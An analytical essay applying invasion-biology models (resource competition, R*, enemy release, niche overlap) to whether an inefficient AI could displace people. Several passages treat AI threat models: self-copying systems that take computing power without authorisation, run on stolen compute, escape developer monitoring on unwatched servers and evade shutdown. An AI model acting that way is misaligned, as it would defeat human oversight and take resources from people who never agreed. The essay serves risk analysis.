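# Invasion biology as a model for how a less efficient AI could displace incumbents

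## The argument and the ideas it borrows from ecology

Invasion biology studies species that people have carried, deliberately or by accident, beyond their native range and that then survive, multiply and spread. Some of these species displace resident species even though they use water, light or nutrients no better. They may have left their predators and diseases behind, or they may do something the residents have never had to cope with. Similarly, an AI system could in principle displace people or institutions that do the same work more cheaply. Whether the comparison holds depends on how invasions work.

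### Grasses and cattle in California

Two centuries ago, native perennial bunchgrasses grew in California's grasslands, with native annual herbs and grasses among them. Annual plants from the Mediterranean have since taken over. *Agricultural Research* (2004), a magazine of the US Department of Agriculture, put the share still covered by native perennial grasses at 2 percent.

The native perennials appear to compete better for resources than the invaders that now hold the ground. In *Invasion, competitive dominance, and resource use*, Seabloom, Harpole and colleagues (2003) tested this by sowing native perennials back into a grassland in southern California. They put the invaded area at 9.2 million hectares. The natives needed less nitrate, light and deep soil water than the invaders. Once sown, they markedly reduced the invaders' numbers and seed output. The team concluded that the invaders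 may dominate because of past disturbance, and because the native perennials are now very rare and spread their seed poorly.

HilleRisLambers, Yelenik and colleagues (2010), in *California annual grass invaders*, compared invasive annual grasses with native annuals. In a cattle pasture in Santa Barbara County, they sowed six Mediterranean grasses and five native annuals in 120 small plots, some with a single species and some with all eleven mixed, and fenced cattle out of half the plots. In the ungrazed single-species plots, they measured how much nitrogen, phosphorus, soil moisture and light each species left unused. Ecologists call this level R* ("R-star"). The theory of resource competition predicts that the species with the lowest R* wins, because it can live on less of the resource than its rivals need. The team found no significant difference in R* between natives and invaders for any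 of the four resources.

Cattle made a difference in the mixed plots. Natives made up 59% of the plant mass behind the fences, but only 24.5% of the plant mass and less than 10% of the seed where cattle grazed. HilleRisLambers and colleagues suggest this may be because the Mediterranean grasses had lived with livestock for over 6,000 years, while California's plants had seen little sustained grazing since the large herbivores died out more than 10,000 years ago. They call the grasses "passengers" of a change that cattle drove.

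The cattle experiment was limited to one heavily grazed pasture in one growing season. The species that suffered least from cattle when grown alone were not reliably the ones that did best in the grazed mixtures, so the cattle seem to have altered the competition between plants as well as eating them. Other work suggests that the invaders are stronger competitors. Mordecai's *Controls over native perennial grass exclusion and persistence in California grasslands* fits a model to data from several field experiments. In that model, the annuals exclude the native perennials on average, though the likely range of outcomes also includes stable coexistence. *Initial success of native grasses is contingent on multiple interactions* reports that newly sown native grasses did far worse alongside exotic annuals than without them, so the invaders can compete strongly, at least against seedlings. The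 experiments with cattle and with added seed support the narrower claim that an invader with no measurable advantage in resource use can still take most of a landscape if something else harms the residents more than it harms the invader.

### The argument in four steps

In what follows, an invader is a species, or by analogy an AI system, that enters a setting where it has no history and spreads there. An incumbent is a resident species, or by analogy the people and institutions that now hold a role or a resource. The argument then goes:

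1. Some invaders displace incumbents without being more efficient than they are.
2. They can do so because the defences that would hold them down are missing in the new place, or because their methods are new to the incumbents.
3. Some AI systems would meet few countermeasures, meaning anything that raises the rate at which people shut them down or that cuts off their resources.
4. So a high cost per instance does not by itself rule out displacement.

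These steps appear to have no single author. The ecology comes from field studies, and the application to AI comes largely from online arguments about whether machines must outperform biology before they can threaten it. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* also makes the comparison. It covered a study of AI systems that could reproduce and evolve, although the concern there is mainly that such systems would adapt to evade controls.

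The argument removes only one reason for thinking displacement is impossible, which is that the AI system is too inefficient. It does not show how likely displacement is.

The California case is stronger evidence for the claim that efficiency is unnecessary than for the explanation based on missing defences. The cattle ate both invaders and natives, so the invaders had not escaped an enemy, but they withstood the grazing better. The natives lacked a defence against this grazing, which began at about the same time as the invaders arrived. An AI counterpart might be a company that moves all its work into software and written records for its own reasons, making its staff easier to replace before any AI system arrives.

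### From arrival to displacement

Most species that people move around never become invaders, and ecologists divide the process into stages to see where they fail. Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, in *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (2011), merged a scheme popular with botanists and one popular with zoologists into a single sequence of transport, introduction, establishment and spread. IPBES's *invasion stages*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, lists the same four. A species has to cross geographic barriers, then escape captivity or cultivation, which most house plants never do, then survive and reproduce, and then disperse into places increasingly unlike the one where it started.

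Establishment means that the invader maintains itself without further introductions. Blackburn and colleagues stress that establishment is a property of populations. Individuals may survive and breed while the population still dwindles, because its long-term growth depends on the geometric mean of its growth over many generations. If a population doubles in good years and loses 60% in bad ones, one good year and one bad year together leave it a fifth smaller (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), even though the simple average of 2 and 0.4 is 1.2. A species that fails to establish can still succeed when introduced to the same place again, as starlings did in New York.

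Many accounts of invasion add impact as a last stage. Blackburn and colleagues deliberately left it out, because impact and spread can each occur without the other. A single fox that got onto Garden Island in Western Australia had an impact without founding a population, and some widespread alien species seem to do little harm. Displacement is a kind of impact in which the incumbent declines or disappears because of the invader. It is a stronger outcome than establishment and needs separate evidence.

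For AI, the interesting barrier is captivity. A model that runs on its developer's servers, where staff can switch it off, is in roughly the same position as a house plant, but it might still displace people. Wheat covers former prairie because farmers sow it every year, and an AI system that customers keep paying for could similarly replace workers without establishing in the ecologists' sense. Self-spreading AI systems, which obtain computing power and start more instances of themselves without authorisation, would have to establish.

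Farmers stop sowing a crop that doesn't pay, and customers can drop an AI system that charges too much per task. If a self-spreading system runs on stolen computing power, however, the cost falls on someone who never agreed to pay it. The system still needs enough computing power to keep going, but it doesn't need customers who consider it good value.

### Three meanings of efficiency

Efficiency is output per unit of resource used, and people in this debate have at least three different outputs and resources in mind.

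Ecologists use "efficiency" to mean how much new growth, or how many offspring, a species produces from a given amount of nitrogen or light. (R* is a related measure, the lowest level of a resource at which a species can maintain its population.) Computer engineers often mean the energy used per computation. Employers mean the money spent per task, so the useful measure for them is the cost ratio, which is an AI system's cost to complete a task divided by a human's cost to complete the same task.

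A machine can use far more energy than a human and still be competitive on cost. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and the discussion below it, the GPU programmer Jacob Cannell put the human brain's power use at about 10 watts. He guessed that running a small number of instances of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, took a cluster that drew about 10 kilowatts, a thousand times as much. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity cost one dollar an hour, less than almost any wage in a rich country. The chips cost a good deal more than the electricity, so this is nowhere near a full cost ratio.

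The claim that inefficient invaders sometimes win has content only if efficiency refers to the use of resources, measured apart from the losses that enemies inflict. If efficiency means whatever makes a population grow, every successful invader is more efficient than the incumbents by definition, and the Mediterranean grasses were "more efficient under cattle". HilleRisLambers and colleagues kept resource use separate from losses to enemies when they measured R* behind fences.

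### Must a newcomer beat the incumbents on efficiency?

The view that the argument opposes has respectable support in ecology. Fargione, Brown and Tilman (2003), in *Community assembly and invasion*, added species to experimental prairie plots and found that the residents held back newcomers with similar needs by using up the resources first. Invaders did worse in more diverse plots. It is easy to infer from these results a general rule that a newcomer will starve if it needs more of a scarce resource than the residents do.

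Cannell's post is the fullest argument about AI that relies on efficiency in this way, although he was answering a narrower claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who predicts that advanced AI will probably drive humanity extinct. In the scenario that Cannell attributes to him, an AI system slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, improves its computing efficiency by many factors of ten, invents microscopic machines that outperform living cells, and kills everyone within days. This scenario requires existing designs to have a lot of room for improvement. Yudkowsky thought they did, and estimated that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires.

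The physical floor in question is the Landauer limit, the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information: E = kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cannell objected that a synapse does something closer to an analog multiplication than to flipping a switch, which costs far more than one bit's worth of energy, and that moving signals along the wiring costs more again. On his accounting the brain sits close to the practical limit for conventional computing. He made a similar claim about cells, which copy DNA and move matter about with nearly the least energy possible, so that no designed replicator could do much better. If both claims are right, the sudden leap has nowhere to go. (Other forum members disputed the physics of the brain claim within days.)

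Cannell's argument does not imply that inefficient AI is harmless. He wrote that if AI does end humanity, it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people in the economy. But readers could easily take "AI has no great efficiency advantage" to mean "AI cannot overpower us", and the best-known reply challenged that inference. A commenter writing as habryka pointed out that a superintelligent system could just build a brain the size of a factory. He noted that humanity uses very little of its energy to run brains, and that the output of one power plant might be enough. Another reader recalled an earlier exchange comparing birds with jets, in which a bird may use fewer calories to fly a mile, but a jet is faster and carries more passengers.

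Cannell conceded that brute force can overcome inefficiency to a degree, and that energy would not be an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI, but he maintained that it would be for AI far beyond that level. He also asked for calculations. A one-gigawatt plant could run about a million GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. In 2023 such a data centre would have cost over $100 billion, and by his figures Nvidia, the main supplier, made fewer than 100,000 of its high-end GPUs a year. Those were constraints of 2023, and they concerned the supply of chips much more than the efficiency of thinking, which is more or less what habryka had said.

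The reply seems right that an inefficient system can do a great deal with enough hardware and power, but it doesn't explain how the system gets them or why nobody takes them away. A population can make up for poor efficiency by taking in more or by losing less, and habryka's factory example only covers taking in more. How far lower losses can compensate has to be worked out with a formula. Another commenter on the same post came closer to addressing losses. He worried about a moderately capable AI system that spreads across computers and doesn't care whether people catch and delete particular copies. He noted that much of our protection against terrorism depends on offenders fearing for their own safety. The threat of punishment would therefore not protect the incumbents against such a system. Deleting the copies would still work if somebody could find them faster than new ones start.

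### Organisms without enemies

Another forum discussion in 2023 came closer to the invasion argument. It was about "grey goo", an old scenario in which self-copying microscopic machines consume the living world. The original post argued that this was unlikely because life is already so efficient that artificial machines would struggle to beat it.

One commenter accepted the point about machines but doubted that it made anyone much safer. He suggested that an altered organism would not need a better metabolism if no existing virus or predator could attack it. He conceded that such an organism could not thrive in some habitats and that enemies would presumably appear eventually, but he worried about the damage in the meantime, which he guessed would unfold over years. Another participant expected energy limits and the physical barriers that protect existing life to slow the process to centuries.

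Nobody in that exchange offered data, and the difference between years and centuries determines whether the result is a disaster or something people could manage. Still, the commenter distinguished how well an organism uses energy from how much of its population dies, which the original post had treated as one question. He also conceded that enemy release, an invader's escape from the predators, parasites and diseases that limited it at home, may be temporary. The same caveat applies when the reasoning is extended to AI.

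### How this differs from the second species argument

A more familiar biological analogy in writing about AI compares humans to apes. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and two co-authors, argues roughly that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive abilities, that humans will lose control of the future if another "species" with better abilities appears, and that AI will be that species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a version of this the gorilla problem.

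Unlike that argument, the invasion argument does not depend on superiority, so it can apply to systems that are worse than people at most things. The Mediterranean grasses had a narrow advantage. They coped better with cattle, which would have helped them little in a California without livestock.

The two arguments also fare differently against the same objections. AI Impacts records the objection that intelligence doesn't track dominance among animals in general. Elephants, for example, are much cleverer than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. This counts against the view that cleverness decides the outcome, but is consistent with the view that defences do. AI Impacts also lists the objection that humans may owe their position to culture and stored knowledge more than to individual brains. This is a bigger problem for the invasion argument, because culture gives incumbents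 defences that grasses lack, including courts, passwords, auditors and people who monitor servers for unusual behaviour.

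## How a less efficient competitor can win

To work out how far low losses can make up for poor efficiency, it is enough to imagine two populations living on one resource. Let R be the amount of the resource that is still available. Each population then grows, per head, at the rate

eR − m − h

where e is the growth an individual gets per unit of available resource, m is its ordinary loss rate (old age, bad weather) and h is its loss rate to enemies. The population grows when the result is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

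Noonburg and Byers (2005), in *More Harm Than Good*, used an equation of this form for a native and an introduced species that share a food source and a predator. They split e into how fast an individual takes up the resource and how much it grows per unit taken up. Only the second is efficiency in the sense of output per unit used. A wasteful species can raise its e by eating more, which is the biological version of habryka's factory-sized brain. In the example below, both populations take up the resource equally fast, so any difference in e is a difference in efficiency.

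### The break-even level

A population stops growing when eR equals m + h, so its break-even resource level is

R* = (m + h) / e

This is the R* from the California experiments, but it also includes losses to enemies, so the same plant has a higher R* where cattle graze than where a fence keeps them out.

If two populations share a single resource, the one with the lower R* excludes the other. Ecologists often call this Tilman's rule, after David Tilman, who built a theory of competition around it. A growing population uses up the resource until the amount left, R, falls to that population's break-even level, R*. A rival with a lower R* can still grow, so it pulls R down further, and the first population starts to shrink. Both could hold steady only if one value of R satisfied two different break-even equations. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) gives this argument in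 general form.

Now take an invader that gets half as much growth from each unit of resource as the incumbent, but has no enemies:

| | e | m | h | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Invader | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |

When the invader arrives, the incumbent is holding R at 6, so the invader grows at 0.05 × 6 − 0.2 = 0.1 per head. As the invader multiplies, R falls towards 4, where the incumbent's growth is 0.10 × 4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per head. The incumbent eventually disappears, although it is twice as efficient. Without enemies, the incumbent would have broken even at an R of 2, and the invader could not have established itself.

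The invader's advantage is fragile, however. If enemies start to take more than 0.1 of its population per unit of time, only a quarter of the share they take from the incumbent, its R* rises above 6 and it loses.

In general, the invader wins if its relative efficiency exceeds its relative total losses:

e(invader) / e(incumbent) > (m + h)(invader) / (m + h)(incumbent)

In the example, 0.5 is greater than 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. An invader with no enemies and the same ordinary losses as the incumbent could therefore be about a third as efficient and still break even, because enemies cause two-thirds of the incumbent's losses. To get away with being a tenth as efficient, it would need an incumbent that loses 90% of its dead to enemies. For a thousandth, the figure is 99.9%. Escaping enemies can make up for a moderate handicap, but a handicap of a thousand is out of reach in almost any realistic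 case unless the invader's ordinary losses are tiny too. (They might be, for software. With m at 0.02 instead of 0.2, the invader in the example could be a thirtieth as efficient as the incumbent.)

People often leave out losses when they state the rule. The blog essay *The Limits to AIs* applies it to humans and machines, claiming that the more efficient species displaces the other and that AI systems are far more efficient. But the rule favours the species with the lowest R*, and efficiency is only one of the factors that determine R*.

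The rule has held up fairly well. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75% of tests supported Tilman's predictions, and a review of 25 studies of phytoplankton (drifting algae) in which all but two gave strong support. Most of the tests have been on algae and a few grasslands, where experiments are practical. In California, the species with lower R* for nitrogen and light made up more of the mixed plots when there were no cattle, but this correlation disappeared when cattle were present. The cattle also seem to have altered the competition between the plants, so adding a fixed h for each species would probably not restore the correlation.

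### When the invader feeds the enemy

A fixed h is too simple, partly because enemies multiply when they have more to eat. Holt (1977), in *Predation, Apparent Competition, and the Structure of Prey Communities*, argued that two prey species with a common predator should reduce each other's numbers even if they never compete for anything, provided that the predator's numbers depend on its food supply. An increase in one prey species supports more predators, which then reduce the other prey species. He called this apparent competition because it looks to an observer just like competition for resources.

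Suppose the resource in the example stands at 10 when unused. The incumbent can then survive losses to enemies of up to 0.10 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.8, twice its present 0.4. An invader that lives on a different resource, but feeds enough predators to more than double their number, would wipe out the incumbent without touching its food. This effect, called apparent competition, seems to be common on seashores between the tide lines. Holt and Bonsall (2017) cite a survey of experiments there, about 25% of which showed it.

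Native predators can protect a place by eating an invader, but they can also help the invader displace a native species. In the model that Noonburg and Byers studied, a predator with a weak preference for the invader gains too little from it to threaten the native species, and one with a very strong preference eliminates the invader from the area. In between, the invader supports enough predators to eliminate the native species. By their approximate formula, this middle range covers 60% of the range of predator preferences that allow the invader to establish itself. The figure rises to 90% if the resource grows back four times as fast, and falls to 40% if the predators die 50% faster. They note that the formula overstates the danger to the native species and that the model still needs testing in the field.

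An AI version would need an enemy that grows by exploiting AI systems and then attacks everyone else. For example, criminals could get rich by hijacking poorly secured AI agents and spend the proceeds on attacking ordinary firms. A high loss rate among AI systems therefore does not necessarily help the incumbents, because whoever collects what the AI systems lose may use it against them.

### Establishing without displacing

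When species compete for a single resource, any invader that can establish itself displaces the residents completely. Real invasions seldom end this way, because the invader and the residents usually need only some of the same resources.

Peter Chesson's *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* describes partial sharing of resources with two numbers. Niche overlap, r, runs from 0, where two species share no resources, to 1, where they use the same ones. The fitness ratio, k, is the invader's average fitness divided by the incumbent's. Here, a species' fitness in a particular place is the most resource it could harvest there minus the amount it needs to hold its numbers steady, all divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in supply. Predators raise the amount a species needs to hold steady, so they lower its fitness.

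A fitter species harms its rival only to the extent that their niches overlap. In Chesson's model, r is that overlap and k is the invader's fitness divided by the incumbent's. The invader establishes itself if k is greater than r, but it displaces the incumbent only if k is greater than 1/r. If k is between r and 1/r, both persist.

With a single shared resource, Chesson's formula for a species' fitness reduces to the resource's level when nobody is using it minus the species' R*. If that level is 10, the invader in the example has a fitness ratio of (10 − 4) / (10 − 6) = 1.5. The ratio changes with losses to enemies. The table shows three cases, first with complete overlap and then with an overlap of 0.5, assuming the fitness ratio stays the same when the species share less.

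| Invader's h | Incumbent's h | k | Outcome if r = 1 | Outcome if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.7 | Invader fails | Both persist |
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.5 | Incumbent disappears | Both persist |
| 0 | 0.56 | 2.5 | Incumbent disappears | Incumbent disappears |

At an overlap of 0.5, the thresholds for k are 0.5 and 2. An invader with k = 0.7 is less fit than the incumbent but still establishes itself, because it can live on resources the incumbent doesn't use. An invader with k = 1.5 is fitter and becomes common, but the incumbent survives on its own part of the niche. An invader with k = 2.5 is above the upper threshold, and the incumbent disappears.

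Since 1/r is never below 1, an invader has to be fitter than the incumbent to displace it, but it can be much less efficient. Anyone arguing that an inefficient AI system will displace people therefore has to name the losses that people suffer and the AI system does not, and show that they are large enough.

MacDougall, Gilbert and Levine (2009), in *Plant invasions and the niche*, applied this theory to invasions and concluded that the differences that help a newcomer get in, such as deeper roots or a diet of unused food, also limit the damage it does. They suggest that this is why most introduced species that establish stay rare and harmless. They class escape from enemies as a fitness advantage instead, because it helps the invader whether it is rare or common. The most damaging invaders should be those that need the same resources as the residents and are much better at getting them or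 at surviving.

An invader can also establish itself by using one resource and then harm residents by depriving them of another. Some invasive plants take nitrogen from the air, which most residents cannot do, so the two groups hardly compete for it. But the extra nitrogen makes the invaders grow tall and shade out the residents.

MacDougall and colleagues also reinterpret the California seed-sowing experiment in these terms. The invading grasses and the natives could each increase where the other dominated. By the theory, that is coexistence, whatever the hills of California look like today, so the appearance of a landscape is not reliable evidence of displacement.

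### What the symbols mean for AI

The equation carries over to AI systems if one is careful about what each term counts.

| Symbol | For a grass | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| R | Available nitrogen, water or light | Money or computing power that the system could still obtain |
| e | Growth per unit of resource | Additional running instances supported per unit of money or computing power |
| m | Death from age or weather | Instances that expire through unpaid bills, hardware faults or retirement |
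| h | Losses to grazers and disease | Instances that people find and shut down |
| r | Overlap in needs | Overlap between what the system and the incumbents live on |
| k | Relative fitness | The system's ability to keep itself going on those resources, relative to the incumbents' |

AI individuals are harder to count than plants. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. Since every instance uses the same amount of computing power, a less efficient AI is one with a lower yield, where yield is the number of new instances that one instance can pay for in a normal cycle of training and deployment.

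For an AI system that covers its own costs, R is money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how such a system might collect payments in cryptocurrency, pay for its own computing and storage, and buy more machines for copies of itself once its savings passed a set amount. To break even, its expected revenue would have to cover its running costs. If it ran out of money, it would stop. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the same point about companies run by AI systems, which cannot buy the computing power their models need if they run out of money.

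*OpenLife* (2026) already tests some of this. It gave six AI agents a budget that they had to replenish to keep running, and no assigned task. People still created the agents' accounts and repaired failures, which kept m in the equation low.

The output that matters for e is more instances, which can be very different from the output customers pay for. Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, models AI systems that put part of their output into more hardware and leave the rest for people to consume. A system that puts all its output into hardware for further copies can outgrow one that is better at producing goods but gives most of them away. This is a second way for an AI system to spread despite being worse at its job, and it does not involve enemies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions both kinds of advantage, arguing that copies that earn money more efficiently,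 evade detection better or resist interference will outcompete the rest.

Shutdowns also differ from grazing in their timing. Cattle eat a little grass every day, but instances that share a model or data centre can all go down at once. Lo and Zhao build their model around such shared failures, and a family of AI systems in it dies out at the first one unless people restart it or it can restart itself. If the chance of failure is 2% per cycle, a value they use for illustration, the average loss is also 2%, which would look trivial as h in the equation. Yet a family that cannot be restarted is certain to die out in the long run. The average loss therefore understates an AI invader's risk of extinction, unless the invader has copies that do not depend on the same things.

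The formula also needs values for the incumbents. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and artificial agents symmetrically, as two kinds of entity that use up scarce resources to keep going. For a firm or an occupation, m would cover retirements and ordinary closures. The losses to "enemies" might include lawsuits, fraud, and taxes or rules that apply to human labour but not to software. If these made up a third of an occupation's losses, and its AI rival escaped all of them, the rival could be about two-thirds as efficient and still break even. The figure of a third is invented, and someone would have to measure the real one for a particular line of work before applying the formula to it.

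### Where the model breaks down

The model works best when both sides depend on the same resources, and people and AI systems often don't. Translators and AI systems compete for nearly all of the same employer spending on translation, but translators can do other work, and they don't need computing power to live. The overlap in resources may be close to 1 for a particular job and much lower for the people who do it, so an occupation can disappear without its members starving. *The Limits to AIs* compares this with the treeline on a mountain, above which grass doesn't compete with trees for sunlight, and raises the possibility that shortages of minerals or sunshine might leave similar refuges for humans. That is possible, but a treeline exists because trees cannot grow above it, and it is not obvious where AI systems would be unable to operate.

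People also produce much of what AI systems need, whereas native grasses do not produce the nitrogen that invaders use. An AI system that depends on paying customers loses its income if it ruins them. In the model by Lo and Zhao, AI systems that cannot restart themselves cannot drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking population is less able to restart them after a failure. This protection ends once the systems no longer need people.

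Supply can also grow, which makes displacement harder. In the example, the fitness ratio was 1.5 when the unused resource was 10. If it were 100, the ratio would be 96/94, or about 1.02, and the invader could displace the incumbent only if their overlap were almost complete. Abundance also helps the more efficient competitor because, whenever R is above 8, the incumbent in the example grows faster than the invader despite its enemies. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) shows that a regularly varying supply can let several species persist on one resource. An expanding economy, or a rapidly growing stock of chips, could therefore postpone displacement for a long time. It would not keep the invader out, since the invader also grows when resources are plentiful.

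Competitors also do not all draw from the pool on equal terms. *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation* (2019) finds that a species with first claim on a resource can coexist with a rival that has a lower R*. Property and long contracts give human incumbents something like a first claim, which theft removes. In the equation, growth per head is also the same for the first invader as for the thousandth, which would be wrong for AI agents that need partners.

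The biggest difference is that people can plan. Unlike a bunchgrass, they can decide to raise the invader's h, and in the example they would need to raise it only from 0 to a little over 0.1. They can also choose which systems to help. Lo and Zhao find that if people preferentially restart the AI systems that have benefited them, helpful systems can spread even though being helpful slows their growth. But telling helpful systems from the others takes effort, and when everyone shares the benefits equally, people who leave this work to others do better than those who do it. A population that could easily stop the invader may therefore fail to, because nobody benefits from going first.

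## Escape from natural enemies

In the worked example, the invader won because it lost nothing to enemies. Real invaders rarely reach a place with no enemies at all, so in *Hypothesis Description* (2024), Heger, Jeschke and colleagues removed the word "absence" from an earlier definition of enemy release. In their version, reduced pressure from enemies in the new range contributes to an invader's success.

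The best-known version of the idea, which concerns plants, comes from Keane and Crawley's *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis* (2002). They called the experimental evidence equivocal. Supporters had relied heavily on the successes of biological control, the deliberate introduction of an enemy to suppress an invader, but Keane and Crawley pointed out that these don't test the hypothesis directly. If an imported beetle cuts back a weed, then enemies can harm that weed, but the weed may have spread for some other reason.

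### A chain of claims

The hypothesis links several claims, and the explanation fails if any one of them is false. (A specialist enemy attacks one or a few species, while a generalist attacks many.)

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Few enemies travel with the invader | Lists of its enemies at home and abroad |
| Specialists in the new place don't attack it | Records of which local species feed on it or infect it |
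| Generalists attack it less than they attack residents | Damage to both, growing side by side |
| Its losses therefore fall | Survival and growth with and without enemies, in both places |
| Its population grows and spreads for that reason | Population growth with and without enemies, and a check on other causes |

*Testing major invasion hypotheses with the Hierarchy-of-Hypotheses approach*, a 2014 conference abstract, explains why ecologists began to separate such claims. No single study can test a hypothesis this broad, so each study tests a narrower form of it, and the results of two studies can conflict because they tested different forms.

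Heger and Jeschke sorted the literature in this way in 2014. *When the novelty wears off* reports that they found more evidence against enemy release than for it. Invaders often carry fewer or less varied pathogens than they did at home, but there was little evidence that they have fewer generalist pathogens than native species, suffer less damage or perform better.

### What stays behind

The best evidence for the first claim comes from disease records. Mitchell and Power (2003), in *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens*, studied 473 plant species from Europe that had become naturalised in the United States. They compared the viruses and fungi (rusts, smuts and powdery mildews) known to infect each species in the two places. The average plant species had 84% fewer fungal species and 24% fewer virus species in the United States than in Europe.

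Torchin and Mitchell (2004) reviewed this work together with a matching study of animals that Torchin had led. The animal study covered 26 species, including crabs, fish, birds and toads. The average species had 16 kinds of parasite in its native range, mostly worms, and brought only three of them to the new range. Kelly et al. (2009) note that the invaders then picked up about four more, which left them with fewer than half as many kinds as in their native range. The share of animals infected also fell by more than half.

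Torchin and Mitchell give several reasons why invaders lose their natural enemies. People usually move only a few individuals, which may happen to be healthy, and sometimes move them at a life stage when they carry no infection. Some parasites need two or three host species to complete their life cycles and can't find them all in the new place. Others die out because the first invaders live too far apart to infect one another.

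Repeated introductions undo some of this escape from enemies. Black rats, which have arrived in many places repeatedly, kept 38% of their native parasites, about twice the average. Crops also kept more of their diseases than wild plants did. The 72 crops in Mitchell and Power's sample had 64% fewer fungi in the United States than in Europe, compared with 90% fewer for the other 401 species.

An AI system could escape its enemies in much the same way. If somebody copies a model to a server its developer doesn't watch, the developer's monitoring software and security staff don't oversee that copy.

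### Do fewer enemies mean lower losses?

A list of enemies gives no direct measure of the harm they do. Torchin and Mitchell write the benefit of escape as a difference between two sums. In the notation used here, it is

fall in h = Σ (M × V) at home − Σ (M × V) abroad

where M is how abundant each enemy is on the host and V is how much harm it does. They knew of no study that had measured every term.

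Suppose a plant has ten enemies in its native range. Nine are mild and each adds 0.01 to its loss rate, and one is severe and adds 0.31, for a total of 0.40. If the plant escapes only the nine mild enemies, it has 90% fewer enemies, but its loss rate falls by less than a quarter. Escaping only the severe one cuts the loss rate by more than three-quarters, even though nine of the ten enemies remain.

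Comparing lists of a species' enemies in its native and introduced ranges can miss an escape, because an enemy found in both may be rarer or less deadly in the new range. Bladder campion, a European wildflower, suffers from a smut fungus that also occurs in North America, but Torchin and Mitchell report that the fungus was present in 36% of native populations and only 8% of introduced ones. Black cherry, an American tree that has invaded Europe, encounters the same group of soil pathogens on both continents. *Impotent pathogens and invasive success* reports that the American strains killed at least 64% more seedlings than the European strains did.

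Horseweed, a North American plant that has spread across much of the world, is harder to explain by enemy release. Journal of Ecology Blog's *A global invasion and divergence in plant-pathogen interactions* (2026) describes a comparison of 17 populations from its native range with 17 from Europe, Asia and the Middle East. The plants abroad had more kinds of fungal pathogen, where enemy release predicts fewer, yet they still did better than the native populations in the field and in the glasshouse. The full paper, *Eco evolutionary shifts in interactions* (2026), adds that the populations from abroad gathered more pathogens in the soil around their roots but suffered less from soil organisms in a later round of the experiment. They seem to have become better defended, so horseweed may lose little to its enemies abroad without having escaped them.

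A much broader compilation suggests that a drop in the number of enemy species often isn't matched by an equal drop in the harm they do. In *How strong is enemy release?*, Zeng, Schembri and colleagues gathered 691 comparisons covering plants, animals and algae. Release was strong when researchers had counted kinds of enemy, weaker when they had measured damage, and not statistically significant when they had measured the host's fitness (its performance or reproduction). In 36% of the comparisons, the introduced population was under more pressure from enemies.

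A list of the laws and security tools that could be used against an AI system, like a list of fungi, is not enough to estimate h. That would require knowing how many instances were running and how many of them people found and shut down.

### Compared with home, or with the neighbours?

Zeng and colleagues found that introduced species faced, on average, 30% of the enemy pressure they had at home, and 57% of the pressure on native species of the same genus in the new place. An invader can face far less enemy pressure than it did at home but have very little advantage over its new neighbours, if they don't suffer much from enemies either.

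Studies of leaf damage show a similar split. Xirocostas et al. (2023), in *The great escape*, measured damage to 16 plant species at 12 locations in Europe, where they are native, and Australia, where they are not. The plants suffered about seven times as much damage in Europe. Comparisons between introduced plants and their native neighbours usually find a smaller difference. Xu et al. (2020), in *A global analysis of enemy release and its variation with latitude*, found that plant-eaters did less damage to introduced species than to natives, but the difference was significant only for woody plants. *Global test of the enemy release hypothesis reveals similar patterns of herbivory* found that plant-eaters damaged native and introduced plants to a similar degree.

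The comparison with home helps to explain why a species is more common abroad than it was before. Whether it displaces incumbents depends on the comparison with its neighbours, because the break-even rule compares the invader's losses with the incumbents'. In the worked example, the incumbent lost 0.4 to enemies and 0.2 to everything else. An invader with 57% of that enemy pressure would lose about 0.23 to enemies, for a total of 0.43. It could then be about 71% as efficient as the incumbent and still break even. Mistakenly using the 30% figure would put the threshold at 53%, which is much too low.

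Even if enemies caused every death among the incumbents, an invader with 57% of their losses would have to be at least 57% as efficient. Treating "enemy pressure" as a loss rate probably overstates the invader's advantage, because much of the data consists of counts of enemy species. Ordinary enemy release therefore can't explain how a competitor a tenth as efficient would win.

Some invaders do much better than average. On the coast of South Africa, the introduced European mussel has no parasites, while the native mussel it competes with has two, one that castrates it and another that slows its growth and weakens it as a competitor. In a Canadian grassland, soil fungi badly harmed rare native plants but had little detectable effect on five highly invasive ones. Torchin and Mitchell, who describe both cases, note that how plants fared in pots with their own soil organisms accounted for over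 half the variation in how common they were in the field.

An AI system that gets away from its developer has fewer enemies than it had in its original setting, because fewer people can now switch it off. It may still lose instances faster than the firms it competes with lose staff or customers. Judging whether it could displace those firms requires comparing its losses with theirs.

### Taking the enemies away

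The most direct test is to keep enemies away from an invasive plant both at home and abroad and compare the benefit. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* explains that if enemies suppress the plant at home but not abroad, protecting it should help it much more at home. Few researchers have done this, partly because it means running the same experiment on two continents.

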